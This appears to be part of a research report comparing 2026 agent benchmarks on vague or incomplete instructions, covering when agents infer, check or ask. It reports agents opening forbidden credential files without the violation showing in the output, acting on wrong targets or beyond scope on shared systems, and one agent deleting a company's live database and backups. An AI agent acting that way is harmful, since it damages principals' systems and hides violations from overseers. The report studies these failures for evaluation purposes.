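The error floor depends on how much principals vary. If 5% of clients want no handrail and nothing distinguishes them from the others, no delegate can be right about more than 95% of clients. A model that starts by guessing at random can improve a lot before it reaches that limit. Falling error rates on missing gaps therefore refute the missing-information side only if they drop below the share of principals who want something other than the best default.

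Both sides could also protect their view by classifying a gap only after the test, calling the information needed to fill it discoverable if the agent succeeded and missing if it failed. A fair test has to settle beforehand what evidence the agent can reach.

### Requirements that an agent could have found

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone and hid every requirement somewhere the agent could look. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. The phone plays in stereo, so each person would hear only one channel, and the sound balance is set far to the right. Although the user mentions none of this, a helpful agent checks the audio settings, switches to mono, centres the balance, and then restarts the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it.

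An agent passed a scenario only if it met every requirement. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios. Scores rose and fell across OpenAI versions, from 18.5% for GPT-4.1 to 44.9% for GPT-5, 20.5% for GPT-5.1 and 33.7% for GPT-5.2. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter conclude that the skill does not improve automatically with each new version and may depend more on what developers emphasise in training.

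The picture is more regular for models of the same generation:

| Family | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Standard, 33.7% | Pro, 48.3% |
| Claude 4.5 | Sonnet, 28.3% | Opus, 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, 30.2% | Pro, 38.5% |
| Llama 4 | Scout, 11.2% | Maverick, 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B, 9.8% | 120B, 16.1% |

Each score has a margin of error of about four to seven points, so most of these pairs are weak evidence on their own, but all five differ in the same direction. More thinking time added only about 1.5 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and nothing for the other models.

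The low scores partly reflect how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios. When a frontier model solved a draft scenario, they had another model make it harder, and they then kept only scenarios that at least one frontier model failed and at least one passed completely. The 48% pass rate therefore doesn't measure how often models miss what ordinary users leave unsaid. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that stands to gain if developers believe their models need more training of this kind.

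Under the same selection rule, at least one frontier model had passed each scenario, so the information needed to pass was within reach. The failures therefore can't be evidence of an information floor, however low the scores are.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met some requirements but not all. Some agents acted without checking things like the calendar. Others turned on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Many of these errors came from not checking, but an agent can also check and then ignore what it found.

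Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, tried to separate these two kinds of failure. They examined 30 failed GPT-5-mini runs on each of two benchmarks: AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and ALFWorld, which describes household tasks in text. In 11 of the AppWorld runs, the agent never obtained the information it needed, and in 10 it saw the information but didn't use it. On ALFWorld, the numbers were 8 and 20. In one AppWorld task, the user asked the agent to delete a payment card across several apps, but it deleted the card from one app and never checked whether the others had stored it.

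Jiang and colleagues then added a second agent that stops the main agent before any action that changes something. The second agent searches the earlier record for relevant facts, looks up whatever is still missing, and either approves the action or sends it back with the evidence against it. They also told the main agent to check things rather than assume. On the harder AppWorld tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 42.0% to 62.6%, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 73.4% to 84.2%.

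Sonnet, the stronger model, left fewer gaps open than GPT-5-mini, as both sides predict. It had fewer failures to remove, so it gained fewer points from better checking. But the checking removed a similar share of both models' failures, between 35% and 41%, on both the harder and the normal tasks.

Asking GPT-5-mini to reconsider its planned actions without looking anything up lowered its success rate from 42.0% to 40.1%. That fits the information ceiling, since reconsidering adds no evidence. But reconsidering could have helped in runs where the agent had already seen what it needed. Jiang and colleagues found that the model often rejected sound actions because of false assumptions about the apps.

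These results therefore support the prediction that both sides share, although a newer version is sometimes worse than the one before it. They are also weak evidence for the inference side, because many apparent gaps close once an agent checks. However, they count against any assumption that capable agents already check reliably.

### Instructions with a part removed

*AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, tests what happens when an instruction is vague or incomplete. It has 48 tasks, such as writing a sales report, scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a shared folder. Each task comes with one complete instruction and six weakened ones, in which the goal, the context (details such as which data to use and where to submit the result) or the constraints are either vague or missing.

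Five models attempted every version: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses, with three attempts each, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it can see. Each run was scored against the complete instruction, including any part the agent had not received.

| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
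|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

None of the 2,880 runs succeeded when the constraints were missing. This looks like the floor that the missing-information side predicts, though much of the result follows from the test's design.

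In the meeting task, the complete instruction forbids the agent to open protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool that fetches a packet carries a warning that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints omits the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Opening the packet still counts as a violation.

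In this task, the weakened instructions encouraged the agent to do what the principal objected to. Similarly, a client might tell her stair-builder to use anything helpful in the garage, then dismiss him for opening a box labelled "papers for the stairs" because it held her bank details. A careful person would probably have opened the box as well. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the weakened instructions from guidelines that allow this kind of encouragement, so other tasks may contain it too. The zero shows that agents follow a misleading hint, but it is weak evidence of what they do when a constraint is simply absent.

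The version with vague constraints is somewhat fairer because it still forbids retrieving clearly secret material, but it also describes the packet as necessary for the final submission. It was possible to finish the task without breaking the constraints, and agents did so in about a third of these runs.

In one task in this condition, a principal who read only the result could not have detected such violations. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to write a report about website traffic, and it opened the forbidden files in some runs but not in others. All 12 reports, from two harnesses and with either complete instructions or vague constraints, were identical to the last character.

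### Is there a floor?

Two other benchmarks better show which gaps a good prior can fill. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tests agents on software maintenance jobs such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, turns 69 such jobs into 2,208 instructions. Some are less clear about the action, some are less clear about the target, and some place the same job on a shared system where a mistake would affect other people. The system itself stays the same, so only the wording can explain a difference in behaviour.

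When the instruction named the exact target, agents that went ahead did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" when several things were old, this fell to 8.6%, and they acted on a wrong target 75.1% of the time. Vague wording about the action mattered less, lowering the rate of doing only the right thing from 50.9% to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that knows the target can often work out a vaguely worded action, but an agent cannot tell which of several similar targets the user meant.

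*LHAW* found a similar pattern by deleting details from tasks in which agents use software tools. It counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, still solved 75% to 92% of the tasks missing general background, such as the meaning of a technical term or a business's usual practice. They solved only 31% to 37% of the tasks missing a constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit, and 35% to 49% of those missing the name or location of an input.

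This roughly matches the staircase example. General background varies little between principals, so a model can learn it from text, but a threshold or a file name is often arbitrary, like the field name "file_data".

However, neither result measures the floor cleanly. *LHAW* drew half of its 100 tool tasks from a class defined as those where agents failed every trial run. This selection largely built in a score near 50%, and the five models scored between 39% and 47% overall. These tasks may also have been spread unevenly across the kinds of deleted detail. In UnderSpecBench, the simulated systems lack the context that a real employee might use to identify "the old one". Ji and colleagues also tested mostly small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

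To show that errors have a floor, researchers would have to give successive generations of models instructions with the same gaps and see whether errors stop falling. The closest evidence so far comes from comparing models within the same family in *AM-Bench*. Averaged over its six weakened instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 17.0% of runs and the nominally weaker Luna in 13.6%. Among the DeepSeek models, the nominally weaker Flash did better, succeeding in 24.8% of runs compared with 19.5% for Pro.

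The DeepSeek result probably reflects speed more than ability to infer the objective. *AM-Bench* stopped every run after 300 seconds, which cut off 17.5% of Pro's runs and 0.3% of Flash's. Pro also did worse when the instructions were complete. The two GPT models were almost equal with complete instructions, at about 84% and 82%, so the small difference between them on weakened instructions is better evidence that capability helps. Both still lost about four-fifths of their successes when the instructions were weakened.

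These scores are also weak evidence about the newest models. *AM-Bench* tested OpenAI models only up to the GPT-5.6 series, although its researchers used GPT-6 Astra to polish the paper's text. None of the five studies in this section reports a human score beside its main results, and the inference side needs one to support its claim that models increasingly fill gaps as people do. If people also picked the wrong branch three times out of four, the agents' failures would show that the instruction gave too little information, not that the agents were worse than a human delegate.

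The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the table. Current models fail on most gaps that involve arbitrary details, and a stronger model in the same family does only slightly better. No one has tested whether errors on these gaps have stopped falling.

### Do capable agents ask?

An agent that can't identify "the old one" could ask, and then the floor would no longer apply. *LHAW* tested this by letting agents ask a simulated user who knew the deleted details. The five models solved 87% to 100% of the tool tasks with the original instructions, 39% to 47% with details deleted, and 65% to 78% when they could also ask the user. Asking therefore recovered more than half of the loss for most of the models.

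When models repaired real software, their results depended on whether they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and didn't improve.

The models could also judge to some extent when a question was worthwhile. Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 runs when told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, but 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. It asked least often when the user was busy and the missing detail was one that agents could usually work out.

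But the simulated user makes asking look easier than it is, because it is always available and always has the correct answer. The agents also had a tool for asking questions, which many agents in use lack.

*AM-Bench* did not answer agents' questions and counted an agent that asked a sensible question and waited as having failed, so its success rates for missing goals understate how well the agents behaved. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents asked questions in fewer than 5% of those runs.

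Agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about a vague one. *LHAW* similarly suggests that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be more harmful than omitting the phrase, because the agent treats the reference as clear.

In UnderSpecBench, whether agents asked for clarification also depended on what they could notice. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, since they could see several candidates and ask which one the user meant. They didn't ask noticeably more when the job was on a shared system. Ji and colleagues point out that greater danger doesn't by itself give an agent a missing fact to ask about.

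How often an agent asks also depends heavily on the software that runs it, called its harness. In UnderSpecBench, the rate ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek V4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another. In *AM-Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of weakened runs with one harness and 3.0% with another. Ji and colleagues suspect that one factor is whether the harness offers a specific tool for asking the user.

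Capability has a comparatively small and inconsistent effect. GPT-5.6 Sol asked questions in 13.2% of runs, about twice Luna's 6.8%. On the office tasks in *LHAW*, though, Sonnet asked in 79% of runs and the stronger Opus in 48%, and Gemini 3 Flash asked more often than Gemini 3 Pro.

The inference side is right that getting an answer to a question often lets an agent complete a task it would otherwise fail. When a constraint is missing, though, tests contradict its prediction that capable agents will ask before they act, at least for the models and harnesses tested so far. The evidence is mixed for missing goals and vague targets. Developers could probably change how often a model asks without making it more intelligent, by giving it a tool for asking and rewarding good questions in training.

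### How many gaps are truly missing?

The inference side also predicts that people rarely leave needed details out of their instructions. A benchmark that removes details on purpose can't test this prediction. For example, deleting a file name from 100 instructions shows what agents do without the name, but not how often people forget to give it.

*LHAW* tested agents on 233 versions of office tasks with details removed. The agents failed every time on 146 of them and reliably worked out what had been removed on only 15. These proportions don't describe ordinary instructions, because the software that made the versions removed details it had rated as important and hard to guess. Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a detail was missing in this report's sense, because the agents may have overlooked evidence they had, as they often did on AppWorld.

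A better test would start with instructions people wrote at work. Researchers would ask each writer afterwards what they had left out, then check which of those requirements someone could have found in the files, messages and records available to the agent. None of these studies did this, so the prediction is untested.

### Unusual principals

The available benchmarks are even less suited to testing how well subagents serve unusual principals. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had independent experts check that each hidden requirement reflected shared expectations and not the author's quirks. That makes the test fairer, but it also excludes principals whose wishes a shared prior would get wrong. They acknowledge that their scenarios may not represent the expectations of users from different cultures, age groups and technical backgrounds.

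*AM-Bench* and *LHAW* compare each weakened instruction with a single intended task. An agent that fails has missed what that principal wanted, but the scores don't show whether another principal who gave the same instruction would have wanted something more typical.

The closest evidence is still the experiment with a speaker who broke the usual conventions, in which the models mostly kept applying the ordinary assumption. But the experiment compared three models from different companies and did not test whether stronger models are more confident or more often wrong.

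A direct test could give agents built on successive models the same instruction from two principals, one with a common unstated wish and one with a rare one, and ask the agents how sure they are. The missing-information side predicts that stronger models will make fewer errors on the common wish but still make many on the rare one, while growing more confident about both. The inference side predicts that stronger models will ask both principals about the wish or look up records that tell the two apart. Until someone runs such a test, the missing-information side's prediction is supported by the arithmetic of priors but not by trends across models.

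### Does each mistake cost more?

UnderSpecBench comes closest to measuring harm. Ji and colleagues based its tasks on documented incidents, bugs and known tool behaviour. They also describe a 2026 incident involving an agent reportedly working for a company called PocketOS. The user meant it to change only a test system, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit, and the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups.

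Agents in the benchmark acted almost as often on shared systems, where a mistake would spread to other people (64.0% of runs), as on contained ones (65.5%). Depending on the model and harness, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Among only the runs in which they acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%, which the paper's abstract mistakenly presents as a share of all runs.

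DeepSeek V4 had both the most safe successes, at 36.8% of runs, and the most violations, at 46.3%. It acted far more often than the other models and was slightly less likely to go wrong each time. An agent can therefore be more reliable per action and still make more mistakes in total because it acts more. However, the prediction is about how much harm each mistake does, which these counts don't measure.

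How often agents exceed the proper scope seems to depend largely on what they can reach. On jobs that change a single object, such as closing an issue or removing an old file, they did so in 14% to 38% of runs. The rate was 60% on systems that control live traffic and 77% on shared infrastructure, because a change there often affects more than the thing the user named.

None of these studies compares the damage done by stronger and weaker agents, so the prediction that stronger agents do more harm is untested for cases where information is missing. Some stronger agents did more damage in the 2022 experiments with flawed rewards, which is a reason to take the prediction seriously, but those agents were maximising a fixed score. In practice, harm may grow mainly because people give capable agents more access and check them less. According to Anthropic figures that Ji and colleagues cite, Claude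 Code users approve 93% of its permission requests.
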